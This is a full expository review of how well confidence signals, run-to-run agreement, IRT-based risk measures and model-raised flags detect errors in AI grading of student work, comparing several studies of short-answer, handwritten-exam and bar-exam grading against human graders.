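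A measure can be poorly calibrated and still rank errors well. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts, so the average agreement was about 0.97, but only about 74% of the verdicts were correct. That difference of 0.23 accounts for essentially all of agreement's calibration error. A school with some human grades could use them to correct this error, for example by treating full agreement as 77% confidence instead of 100%. The AUROC would not change, because the answers would stay in the same order.

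The AUROCs, averaged over the three datasets, show how well each signal ranks errors:

| Signal | Three small models | Four large models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.57 | 0.55 |

For the small models, the choice of signal made little difference. The two signals that take less compute than agreement did better with the large models than with the small ones, while agreement did slightly worse. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.728, for one model's token probabilities on SciEntsBank.

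The vote counts also limit what any formula could achieve. About 26% of the verdicts were wrong, but the runs disagreed on only 10.5%. Even if every split vote had produced an error, about 60% of the errors would still have been unanimous. The share that disagreement actually exposed was probably much smaller. For a rule that flags any disagreement,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{share of errors flagged} - \text{share of correct grades flagged}}{2}$$

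With an AUROC of 0.56, such a rule would flag roughly 19% of the errors and 7% of the correct grades. These figures are approximate because they pool seven models and three datasets.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also calculated what share of the grades a school could leave unread if it accepted errors in 10% of the unread grades. With agreement, the average share never exceeded 0.4% for either the small or the large models, because the error rate among unanimous verdicts was usually above 10%. With self-reported confidence, the average for the large models reached 31% on SciEntsBank but was only 4% on RiceChem. If the school accepted errors in 5% of the unread grades, the highest share for any model was 19.5%.

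### What an AUROC of 0.668 means for a teacher

GPT-OSS-120B with self-reported confidence was the best-calibrated model in the study, and its AUROC averaged 0.668. If a teacher picked one wrong grade and one correct grade at random, the wrong one would have the lower confidence about two times in three.

Suppose that 24 of 100 grades are wrong, which is close to this model's error rate, and that the confidence values of correct and wrong grades follow bell curves of equal width. A teacher who rereads the 20 answers graded with the lowest confidence will find about eight of the 24 errors, compared with about five in a random 20. To find 90% of the errors, the teacher would have to reread about 78 answers.

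The teacher also has to choose a threshold, which is hard because confidence values cluster near the top of the scale. In the same study, 86% of the self-reported and token-probability values were above 0.8. Fewer than 1% of GPT-OSS-120B's self-reported values were below 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag almost nothing. The clustering may be worse in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

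Confidence values also tend to repeat, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked the model Qwen3-32B for its confidence as it labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different values, and more than half of its responses were exactly 95%. Setting aside the least certain 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next threshold raised accuracy to 98.7% but meant setting aside 39.7% of the labels.

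One remedy for coarse scores uses the probabilities behind the digits. When the model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position, and averaging over them produces hundreds of distinct values. With these values, reaching 98% accuracy required setting aside only 28.1% of the labels. The finer scale gave users more thresholds to choose from but hardly improved the ranking of errors, as the AUROC across four labelling tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

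### Why studies rank the measures differently

In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared the same three kinds of signal and found that agreement had the best average calibration. They used GPT-OSS-20B, one of the seven models in the other study, to grade SciEntsBank answers as correct or incorrect. The calibration error was 0.029 for agreement, 0.051 for self-reported confidence and 0.096 for token probability.

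The most likely reason for the contrast is that Cong and colleagues first used human labels for 10% of the answers to convert each signal into a probability. This step removes general overconfidence, which was agreement's main weakness in the other study. They also sampled at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, which may have produced more disagreement. Agreement still had the largest error of the three signals within a single confidence band (0.279), so it was badly wrong for some groups of answers despite its good average.

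Merdjanovska and colleagues found a technical reason for conflicting rankings. Researchers often plot the accuracy of the answers a system keeps against the share it rejects, and use the area under this curve to compare measures. Agreement among a few runs gives only a few points on the curve, and the area depends on how the researcher connects them. Suppose the runs are unanimous on 80% of the answers and 75% of those are correct. The votes can't distinguish among the unanimous answers, so accuracy should stay at 75% however many of them the system rejects. A straight line to the end of the curve, where accuracy is 100% by convention, instead gives agreement an average accuracy of 87.5% over this stretch.

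Merdjanovska and colleagues tested five methods on four labelling tasks. Agreement had the largest area under the curve when the points were joined with straight lines (0.808), but the smallest when they were joined with steps (0.683), which is the method they recommend. By AUROC, the signals ranked in much the same order as in the grading study, with agreement at 0.573, token probability at 0.623 and self-reported confidence at 0.661.

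Adding information that repeated runs do not contain brought a larger improvement. Cong and colleagues grouped the human-labelled answers by meaning and measured how mixed the labels were within each group. They trained a classifier on this measure, the three confidence signals and answer length. When the system set aside the least certain 40% of answers, accuracy was about 90% on the rest, compared with 70.4% on all answers. Out of 1,000 answers with 296 grading errors, about 236 errors would go to a human and about 60 would remain among the 600 unread grades. The classifier learned from about 450 human labels whether students' answers were correct, so some of the gain may come from it acting as a second grader of the answers.

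### Why disagreement works better in question answering

Disagreement looks like a better warning when models answer questions. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, gave 130 prompts to four models, five times each, and used the entropy of the final answers to predict errors. The AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final answer was wrong in 9.5% of cases when all five answers agreed and in 61.6% when any of them differed. The answers differed in 99 of the 520 cases, and checking those would have found 61 of the 101 errors. In the other 40, the model had given the same wrong answer five times.

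One of the three tasks makes the overall result look better than it would be for grading. In this task, the models had to follow a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. A program checked whether each run met the constraint, and Arana and colleagues calculated entropy from these passes and failures. The same check decided whether the final answer was correct, so the answer could never count as an error when all five runs passed. The AUROC for this task was 0.963. A grading system can't calculate entropy this way, because it would need the reference grade to know whether each run was right.

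On the other two tasks, the AUROC was 0.680 for school mathematics problems and 0.656 for multiple-choice questions. Both are higher than the 0.54 to 0.58 for agreement in the grading study, but by a much smaller margin than the headline figures suggest. The accuracy figures imply 30 errors on the constraint task and 71 on the other two combined. If nearly all of the 30 showed disagreement, as the high AUROC suggests, fewer than half of the 71 did.

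Results from other work on question answering are also mixed. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 measures on three models. In the simplest setting, the best measure for each model had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.87, but the best measure varied by model and setting. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found weak to moderate correlations between agreement and correctness, from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. Its samples agreed strongly on 77% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but 48% of those answers were wrong.

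Wrong runs are more likely to agree when the scale is short. Suppose a model is run five times and each run has a 60% chance of being wrong. If its wrong answers to a mathematics problem are spread evenly over ten numbers, the probability that all five runs give the same wrong number is $10 \times 0.06^5$, or about 0.0008%. A yes/no criterion has only one wrong verdict, so the probability that all five runs give it is $0.6^5$, or 7.8%. A scale from 0 to 3 has three wrong scores, but it behaves much like a yes/no criterion if most errors fall on the score next to the correct one.

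On an ordered scale, disagreement can also be too small to matter. If scores within one point of the correct one count as right, runs split between 2 and 3 may all be right, yet they have the same entropy as runs split in the same proportions between 0 and 3. Variance is higher for the wider split, so it could be better at finding large errors, though a similar distance measure added little in the SURE study.

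## Flags that compare a score with an expected score, tested on real exams

If the expected score comes from outside the runs, for example from the student's results on the rest of the exam, a deviation flag can catch a wrong grade that the model repeats in every run. A zero on an easy step is surprising for a student who solves nearly everything else, however often the model repeats it. A z-score within a set of runs can't catch an error repeated in every run, because the error shifts the mean along with the scores.

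Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, have tested deviation flags on handwritten exams in thermodynamics, chemistry and calculus.

### Predicting a score with item response theory

The ETH flags take their expected scores from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that test developers use to predict which students will succeed on which questions. An item is anything that earns a separate mark, often a single line of the rubric. In the version with two parameters per item, the probability that student $j$ earns credit on item $i$ is

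$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a_i(\theta_j - b_i))}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the student's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a probability of 0.5. With a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, a student of ability 1.5 has a probability of 0.90, and a student of ability −1.5 has a probability of 0.10. If the discrimination were only 0.2, the same two students would have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43, so the prediction would hardly depend on ability. A negative discrimination means that stronger students do worse on the item.

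Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so software starts with guesses and adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the table of grades as well as possible. Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024), in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, warn that the estimates do not always converge. The method also needs many students and many items, and it fails if the rubric has more items than the class has students.

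The table must contain the AI's grades, because a flag saves no work if humans have already marked the exam. Some of the AI's errors therefore affect the expected scores. If the AI wrongly rejects every answer to an item, the item looks very difficult, its expected score falls to about 0, and the wrong zeros look normal. If the AI misreads one student's handwriting throughout the exam, that student's estimated ability falls, which lowers the student's expected scores.

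### The risk measure

The flag depends on the distance between the AI's score $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the predicted score $p$:

$$\text{risk} = |s - p|$$

Take a strong student with a predicted score of 0.9 who makes a real sign error. The AI correctly gives 0, so the risk is $|0 - 0.9| = 0.9$, and any threshold below that flags a correct grade. For an item with a predicted score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, four cases are possible:

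| Student's work | AI score | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.1 | Correct grade, no flag |
| Sign error | 0 | 0.9 | False flag |
| Correct, but the AI misreads it | 0 | 0.9 | Error sent to a human |
| Sign error that the AI overlooks | 1 | 0.1 | Missed error |

When every score is 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 flags grades that differ from the more likely score. A lower threshold also flags grades for items whose score is hard to predict. At a threshold of 0.2, every grade with a predicted score between 0.2 and 0.8 goes to a human, whichever grade the AI gave.

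Under ideal conditions the measure would work very well. Suppose the predictions are accurate and the AI misgrades 10% of answers at random. For 1,000 grades of each kind, a threshold of 0.5 gives:

| | Strong students ($p = 0.9$) | Weak students ($p = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that deserve credit | 900 | 100 |
| Credit wrongly refused | 90, all flagged | 10, none flagged |
| Credit wrongly given | 10, none flagged | 90, all flagged |
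| Flagged grades in total | 180 | 180 |

In both groups, the flags catch 90 of the 100 errors, while a random selection of 180 grades would catch about 18. The AI withholds a tenth of the credit that each group deserves, but a reviewer who reads only flagged answers restores all of it to the strong students and none to the weak ones.

### Thermodynamics

Kortemeyer and Nöhl used the same 252 thermodynamics exams as the 2024 handwriting trial. GPT-4o transcribed the pages and described the diagrams, and GPT-4-Turbo then graded each part of each problem ten times. It gave a percentage of the credit for every rubric item, while the teaching assistants had nearly always given full credit or none. Kortemeyer and Nöhl used the human grades only in the final comparison.

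Unlike in most of the trials described so far, the purpose of the ten runs was to find unclear rubric items. Kortemeyer and Nöhl looked for items whose scores had a large standard deviation across the runs, on the theory that a vague rule leaves more room for interpretation. They also looked for items with negative discrimination, extreme difficulty, or odd correlations with other items. Most of the items for a diagram of an aircraft engine's cycle had a large standard deviation. On another item, the AI had marked every student wrong. Kortemeyer and Nöhl rewrote the suspicious items, had the AI regrade those parts, and repeated the process.

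Rewriting the rubric slightly reduced agreement with the human grades. According to *What a difference two years make*, the AI's total scores explained 47.5% of the variation in the human totals with the original rubric ($R^2 = 0.475$) and 43.5% with the final one. Fixing some items also made others look suspicious. Copying errors in two rubric items went undetected, as did two items that asked for a correct explanation without giving one. Kortemeyer and Nöhl rejected the idea that such statistics could improve a rubric.

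The undetected copying errors may have caused few wrong grades, leaving little for the statistics to detect. The prompt included the text of the problem, so the model could have worked out what the damaged rubric items meant. Few students had attempted some of the affected parts, which would also have hidden any grading errors there.

#### Accepting and rejecting grades

To flag items, Kortemeyer and Nöhl combined the risk measure with two other rules. One set the minimum percentage at which an item counted as correct. The other, which was optional, sent a human every item the AI had marked wrong.

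| Items counted as correct | Highest accepted risk | AI may refuse credit | Share graded by the AI | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 0.5 | Yes | 80% | 0.72 |
| Above 10% | 0.5 | No | 50% | 0.91 |
| Full credit only | 0.9 | No | 21% | 0.96 |

Risk probably contributed little to the best results. The rise from 0.72 to 0.91 came from switching on the rule that only humans may refuse credit. At the strictest setting, the risk limit of 0.9 rejected a full-credit grade only if the predicted score was below about 0.1. Kortemeyer and Nöhl also found that the accuracy of individual grades changed little over a wide range of risk thresholds.

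The shares leave out parts on which the AI gave zero for every item, which the analysis treated as skipped. *What a difference two years make* reports that the teaching assistants gave some credit on 43% of those parts. A school that applied the same rule would need another way to find such parts.

There is also a problem with using $R^2$ here. After filtering, the analysis compares the AI's points with the human's points only on the accepted items, and the number of accepted items differs from student to student. Suppose each accepted item is worth one point, the AI always gives the point, and the number of accepted items has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. If a fifth of these points are wrong at random, the variance of the human subtotals is

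$$0.8^2 \times 10^2 + 25 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 68$$

Differences in the number of accepted items account for 64 of this, so $R^2 = 64/68 = 0.94$. The fit looks excellent even though one in five accepted grades is wrong. *What a difference two years make* notes the same weakness in the filtered totals. Kortemeyer and Nöhl's fitted lines had slopes close to 1, which suggests that their accepted grades were more accurate than those in this example, but a high $R^2$ does not prove it.

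### Chemistry

In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to grade 296 students' work on 46 exam parts, worth 60 points in total. The model received an image of each page of student work with the matching page of the rubric. Teaching assistants had graded the same parts in steps as small as a quarter of a point.

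Cvengros and Kortemeyer ran the grader five times but used the extra runs only to measure its reliability. On total scores, a single run had a reliability of 0.967, and two runs typically differed by about 2.2 points per student. On individual parts, the reliability was 0.836 and the standard deviation between runs was 0.25 points. A flag could use some of this variation, but Cvengros and Kortemeyer did not test whether the parts that varied more had more errors.

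They tested three other filters. The risk filter used a threshold of 0.5. A partial-credit filter accepted a part only if the AI had given at least a certain share of the points. The third filter left drawings and graphs to humans. The table gives the results for the first two, counting a grade as correct only if it matched the human grade exactly:

| Filter | Share of parts graded by the AI | Correct grades among them |
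|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% |
| Risk of at most 0.5 | 85% | 64% |
| AI gave at least half the points | 47% | 65% |
| AI gave all the points | 27% | about 80% |

By this standard, the risk filter did no better than random selection. It sent 2,017 of the 13,616 grades to a human, and about 36% of those were wrong, the same share as among the grades it accepted. Because the published percentages are rounded, the 36% could be anywhere from 30% to 42%. This standard is strict, though, because it counts a quarter-point difference as an error. A risk threshold of 0.5 targets much larger differences, and the filter did improve the fit between the AI's and the humans' total scores. It may have caught some large errors that don't show up in the exact-match figures.

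The partial-credit filter mainly changed the direction of the errors. Without it, the AI gave too few points on 24% of parts and too many on 14%. Among parts that received at least half the points, it gave too few on 11% and too many on 25%. Where the AI gave full points, it could not have given too few, because nobody can deserve more than the maximum, but human graders gave less on 20% of these parts. $R^2$ for this last group was about 0.98 even though these errors remained, as in the calculation above. The typical error was small, at 0.12 points per part.

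Question type was a better guide than the risk measure to which grades should be left to humans. The AI's grade matched the human's on 80% of long answers and 74% of short ones, but on 56% of drawings and 33% of graphs. If humans graded the drawings, the graphs and the parts with several types of response, they would handle 13% of the grades, and exact agreement on the rest would rise from 64% to about 68%. The risk filter sent humans 15% of the grades and left exact agreement unchanged. An instructor can apply the question-type rule before the exam, without a statistical model. When Cvengros and Kortemeyer added the risk filter to their rule about drawings and graphs, it rejected another 8% of parts and brought only marginal improvement.

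### Calculus

Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used GPT-5 to grade 342 first-year exams once each. Their risk measure doesn't require repeated runs, so it can cost much less than a flag based on spread. Without a filter, $R^2$ was 0.85. A risk threshold of 0.3 left 81% of the item grades to the AI and raised $R^2$ to 0.89. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 and not accepting any zeros from the AI raised $R^2$ to 0.95 but left about 70% of the items to humans. The AI gave less than half of the available points on average, so the rule about zeros probably accounts for most of that human work.

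One flagged exam resembles the sign-error example. A strong student made a sign error in the first step of a problem, then continued correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant withheld the first mark but gave credit for the later work, as is usual when an error carries forward. GPT-5 withheld the first two marks and gave 1 point instead of 2. The filter rejected four of GPT-5's grades in a row. Both zeros were surprising for such a strong student, although only the second was wrong.

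GPT-5 generally could not give credit for correct work that followed a mistake, and the carried-forward error was one example. It might well have withheld the second mark on every repeated run. If so, a flag based on spread would have missed an error that the risk measure caught.

Other flags arose because a student's handwriting was illegible, or because the solution was on the wrong page or a loose sheet. The AI graded one page image at a time, so it could give zero for work it never received. A human should look at these cases, and a surprising zero is a good reason to check.

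The IRT model had only 18 rubric items from the exam to use, and most of them separated strong students from weak ones poorly. On a differential equation, for instance, nearly all students earned the first three marks and almost none earned the last. For items like these, the model predicts about the same score for every student, so the flag merely marks the rarer result. Kortemeyer and colleagues suspect that students put less effort into the open problems because multiple-choice questions carried most of the points. They suggest giving the open problems more weight and adding more rubric steps.

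### Flags that the model raises itself

*What a difference two years make* returned to the thermodynamics exams in 2026 with a third kind of flag. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded each exam once from the original pages, without a separate transcription. It also recommended parts for human review, for reasons such as illegible work, conflicting final answers or an ambiguity in the rubric. Three kinds of flag have now been through the same 252 exams:

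| Flag | Share graded by the AI | $R^2$ without the flag | $R^2$ with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over ten runs, added up for the exam | 84% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Risk of at most 0.5, and only humans refuse credit | 50% | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra's own recommendations | 63% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The standard deviation filter did worst, but the comparison is not fair. It accepted or rejected whole exams, so unequal subtotals did not raise its $R^2$ as they did for the other two. The three studies also used different models and left different amounts of work to humans.

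The column without flags is easier to interpret because it covers complete exams. GPT-6 Astra's unfiltered scores agreed with the human grades better than the older system's did after humans had graded half of the items in its place. The new version also changed the rubric and gave the model the whole exam at once, so the model alone may not explain the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's scores were still about 1.8 points too high on average across most of the range, out of a maximum of 69.5.

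Instructors have little control over what GPT-6 Astra flags for human review, because nobody can inspect its criteria and it gives no number on which to set a threshold. On the aircraft engine problem, it flagged more than half of the grading for human review.

*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* shows more clearly how many large errors such flags miss. In its final olympiad selection exam, GPT-5.5 graded 1,724 parts with high confidence and no review flag, and these included the 87 errors of more than a point mentioned earlier. The study's figures for theory and experiment imply about 147 such errors in all, so about 60 were in the other 174 parts, which had lower confidence or a review flag. The flags therefore picked out grades that were much more likely to be wrong, with large errors in about a third of them compared with 5% of the rest, but they missed nearly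 60% of the large errors.

The olympiad researchers had more success than Kortemeyer and Nöhl in fixing rubrics. After a first round of grading, they compared the AI's scores with the official ones and rewrote the grading instructions for three questions with large differences. One rubric offered half a point for the correct shape of a thermodynamic cycle without stating which way the lines should curve, and GPT-5.5 often gave the half point for the wrong curve. On a question about a quantum algorithm with 40 answers, explicit criteria raised the share of AI scores that exactly matched the official ones from 15% to 45%. The average difference fell from 1.1 to 0.4 points out of 3.

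One likely reason for the different outcome is that the olympiad study used human grades. The curve error was so common that it was hard to see in the AI's scores alone, but it was clear when those scores were compared with the official marks. The olympiad study also used a much newer model. As in Chen and Wan's study, the gains may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tested the new wording on the same answers that had prompted it. For one of the three questions, they regraded only the 72 answers with large differences, and some of those differences would probably have shrunk even if the wording had not changed.

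### Comparing with a second reading or with other answers

The expected score can also come from grading the same work in another way. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an exam in which students discuss questions with a chatbot. A hidden grader running on GPT-5.2 updated its assessment after every message and gave one of four grades at the end. Eleven students in an AI literacy course completed 41 attempts, and the grades did not count.

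After the semester, Challen and Zilles had Claude Fable 5, a model from another company, grade the complete transcripts without seeing the original grades. The new grades matched the original ones exactly in 35% of the 40 attempts that had both, and were within one grade in 80%. The original grader had given the top grade 20 times, and Claude gave it twice.

The researchers repeated the second reading with GPT-5.2 to find out whether the model or the procedure was responsible for the difference. Its grades matched Claude's in 65% of cases and the original grades in only about a third. Most of the disagreement with the original grades therefore came from grading message by message. Students were supposed to earn full credit only for ideas they offered without detailed prompting, but the running assessment often gave full credit for points that the chatbot had drawn out.

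A simulated student reproduced the fault. It knew everything but revealed only one fact per question, so it should have received the second-highest grade at most. The original procedure gave it the top grade, while grading based on the whole transcript gave it the third-highest.

Challen and Zilles propose to use the second reading as the final grade and to flag attempts on which the two readings disagree. On their data, this rule would flag 65% of the attempts, mostly because one procedure was more lenient than the other. Removing the difference in average severity first would help, as it would with a panel of models. The second reading is not a reference grade either. Challen and Zilles graded ten of the transcripts themselves and agreed with each other on six.

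In an earlier paper, *Grade Like a Human*, Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to compare graded answers in groups and find scores that broke the rubric or were inconsistent with the rest. To test this, they altered some students' scores on six questions from an operating systems course. The model's accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.72, depending on the question. Shuffling the answers into new groups and comparing them again raised it to between 0.62 and 0.77.

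These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how many scores were altered. If one score in ten was wrong, a reviewer who flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. Random alterations may also be easier to find than real grading errors. When a grader makes the same mistake on all similar answers, the scores are consistent, so comparing them with each other won't reveal the mistake.

### Slips, wrong grades and faulty rubrics

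When a student with a predicted score of 0.9 gets a zero, the student may have slipped, the AI may have misread the page, or the rubric may have left out the student's method. The risk is 0.9 in all three cases. *What a difference two years make* adds that an unusual but valid solution may not fit the pattern of the class. The reference grade can also be wrong. On the chemistry exam, a student wrote Ti, the symbol for titanium, where the answer was Tl, for thallium. The AI gave no point, but a teaching assistant did, probably after misreading the letter. A trial that used the human grade as the reference would count the AI's correct zero as an error.

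Many flags for one student may point to illegible handwriting or misplaced pages, and many flags on one item may point to a problem with its rubric. But a student who prepared for only half the course can also get many surprising scores, and an item can be unpredictable even if its rubric is perfect. On the thermodynamics exam, high risk was more often concentrated in particular students than in particular items.

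A faulty rubric becomes harder to detect as it affects more students. Suppose strong students would normally earn a mark 90% of the time, but the rubric omits a valid method and gives 0 to everyone who uses it. If 5% of strong students use that method, the predicted score for strong students is about 0.86, and a threshold of 0.5 flags every wrong zero. If half of them use it, the predicted score drops to 0.45. The wrong zeros then have a risk of 0.45 and pass the filter, while the correct marks of the other strong students have a risk of 0.55 and go to a human.

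The cause of a flag also determines how much work follows. A student's slip needs no score correction, and a misread page affects one student. If the rubric omitted a valid method, every answer to that item needs rechecking, including the unflagged ones.

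## Spread on answers that human graders also dispute

Some answers have more than one defensible grade. The rubric may not cover what the student did, or a sentence may have two natural readings, so careful graders can give different marks. A model's runs may also differ on such an answer, because each run can follow a different reading. Cong and colleagues call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the answer or from language itself, so improving the model alone can't remove it. They consider it especially common in short answers, which often leave a lot unsaid.

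Ambiguity also makes it less clear which scores should be flagged as errors. If two humans would give an answer different reference grades, the same machine score can count as an error in one study and as correct in another.

### One missing citation, marks of 1, 7 and 8

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 essay answers from a mock bar exam in Thailand, on a scale from 0 to 10. All worked from the same question, official grading regulation and model answer. One candidate correctly concluded that a company had to pay for refrigerators its former directors had ordered, but did not name Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the good-faith exception that decides the case. The examiners gave this answer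 1, 7 and 8.

The regulation gives a correct conclusion 0 or 1 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", but it doesn't specify which category fits an answer that omits a decisive citation. The first examiner treated the omission as decisive, while the second considered the rule implicit in the candidate's argument. The three models the study examined most closely all noted the omission, called the reasoning acceptable and gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

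With a tolerance of one point, whether 5.5 is an error depends on the reference grade:

| Reference grade | Difference | Grading error? |
|---|---|---|
| First examiner: 1 | +4.5 | Yes |
| Second examiner: 7 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Third examiner: 8 | −2.5 | Yes |
| Average of the three: 5.3 | +0.2 | No |

The score is wrong by every examiner's standard but right by their average, a mark that none of them gave.

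Scores varied little between repeated runs, even though human graders disputed the answers. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran each of the three models three times at temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs averaged 0.00, 0.25 and 0.39 points over the 15 answers. Scores for individual answers may have varied more than these averages, and a higher temperature might have produced more spread.

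Comparing different models would have revealed only part of the dispute. On this answer and two other disputed answers to the same question, the strict examiner averaged 1.3, while the other two examiners averaged 6.7 and 7.2. Twenty-two of the 26 models averaged at least 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, but it still gave the refrigerator answer 5.5.

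The examiners agreed well on the other 12 answers. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the three models. Including the three disputed answers lowered the examiners' alpha to 0.36. The sample is very small, and the examiners might have agreed on the disputed answers if they had discussed their standards beforehand.

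### Do a model's reasons vary more on disputed answers?

*Towards Transparent AI Grading* (Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on 2,750 short answers from a public collection, each graded by two people. For every answer, GPT-4 wrote six reasons of at most 30 words at a temperature of 1, then compared them in pairs and grouped those that implied each other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the group sizes. It is 0 if all six reasons mean the same and 1.79 if all six differ. This kind of measure came last at detecting grading errors in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but the target here was the gap between the two human scores.

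| Gap between the human scores, as a share of the scale | Answers | Average semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 1,575 | 0.42 |
| Above 0.2 and up to 0.5 | 1,112 | 0.58 |
| Above 0.5 | 63 | 0.84 |

Average entropy rises with the gap, but individual answers vary so much that entropy is a poor predictor of the gap for any one answer. The correlation was 0.17, so entropy accounted for about 3% of the variation in the gap. Its AUROC for finding answers with a gap above 0.4 was 0.598. The correlation was about 0.2 in biology and English but zero in science and English language arts. Iyer and colleagues suggest that entropy works better where rubrics leave room for interpretation. The zero correlation in English language arts fits poorly with that explanation, since students there interpreted reading passages.

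Two of Iyer and colleagues' examples show how the measure can fail. In one, a reading task about koalas and pandas, both humans gave the same score but the entropy was 1.33. One reason given for a score was that the student had not made a comparison with pythons, and another was that the student had mentioned diets without contrasting them. The researchers take this as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. It may also be that the answer had several faults and each short reason covered a different one, in which case the score was never in doubt.

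The other example is an answer about stretching plastics. Every reason given was that the student had identified the stretchiest plastic but suggested no improvements to the experiment, so the entropy was zero. The two human graders still gave different scores.

Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the entropy may be sampling noise, and that using GPT-4 both to write and to group the reasons could bias the results. They also did not test whether the variance of the scores would have predicted human disputes equally well.

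### Texts that divide people and models

Stronger evidence that people and models find the same cases difficult comes from outside education. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies, 100 per study. Each task was a yes/no question, such as whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat. The three researchers labelled every text independently, without discussing difficult cases, and 13 language models applied the same written rules.

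The authors were unanimous on 1,005 texts and split on 395. They measured disagreement between models by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. In the seven studies with better human agreement, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts with unanimous human labels and 0.250 on the others. A value of 0.250 is about what results when two of 13 models dissent. The averages in the other seven studies were similar, at 0.085 and 0.239.

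Repeated runs of a single model were a less reliable signal. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times per text at a temperature of 1 and counted the texts whose label changed at least once. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the AUROC for detecting texts that humans disagreed on when any label change counts as a flag.

| Model | Label changed, humans unanimous | Label changed, humans split | AUROC |
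|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.50 |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. All seven models labeled the same texts, but the share of disputed texts on which a model's label changed between runs ranged from 2% to 41%. Variation between runs therefore depends heavily on the model as well as on the text's ambiguity.

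Disagreement between human graders doesn't prove that a text is ambiguous either, because people also make slips. In the UCLouvain geometry exam, for example, a grader clicked the wrong box. A long or difficult text can lead both people and models to make mistakes even if it has one correct label.

Nakamura and colleagues tested ambiguity more directly by rewriting the rules for one task, which concerned political content in US foreign-policy documents. They added clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the three authors rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed more with the authors, though two small models did worse with the longer rules. The authors were relabelling texts they had already seen, which may have helped them agree. But crowd workers randomly assigned to the old or new rules also disagreed less with the new ones,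 so much of the original disagreement came from the rules.

### How noisy a reference grade can be

Graders may often disagree even when they use a detailed rubric. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers grade 171 calculus answers with the same criteria as the AI. The reviewers gave exactly the same score on about 45% of the answers. The answers came from three deliberately difficult questions, so agreement would probably be higher on a typical quiz. Exact agreement is also a strict standard. Across 3,851 answers, more than 90% of the AI's scores were within one point of a reviewer's.

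Suppose each of the 171 answers has one correct score, and the two reviewers are equally accurate, err independently and never make the same mistake. They would agree only when both are right. Since they agree on 45% of the answers, each would be right $\sqrt{0.45}$, or 67%, of the time. A perfect grader checked against either reviewer would appear wrong on about a third of the answers.

The models' scores varied between runs on far fewer answers than the reviewers disputed. In three runs each, GPT-4.1-mini gave different scores on 23% of the answers and o3-mini on 27%. The average standard deviation was 0.083 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.319 for o3-mini, almost four times as large, even though both models graded the same transcripts. o3-mini gave three different scores in five cases, which Yu and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in the grading. They did not test this, and o3-mini's greater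 noise could explain some of those cases.

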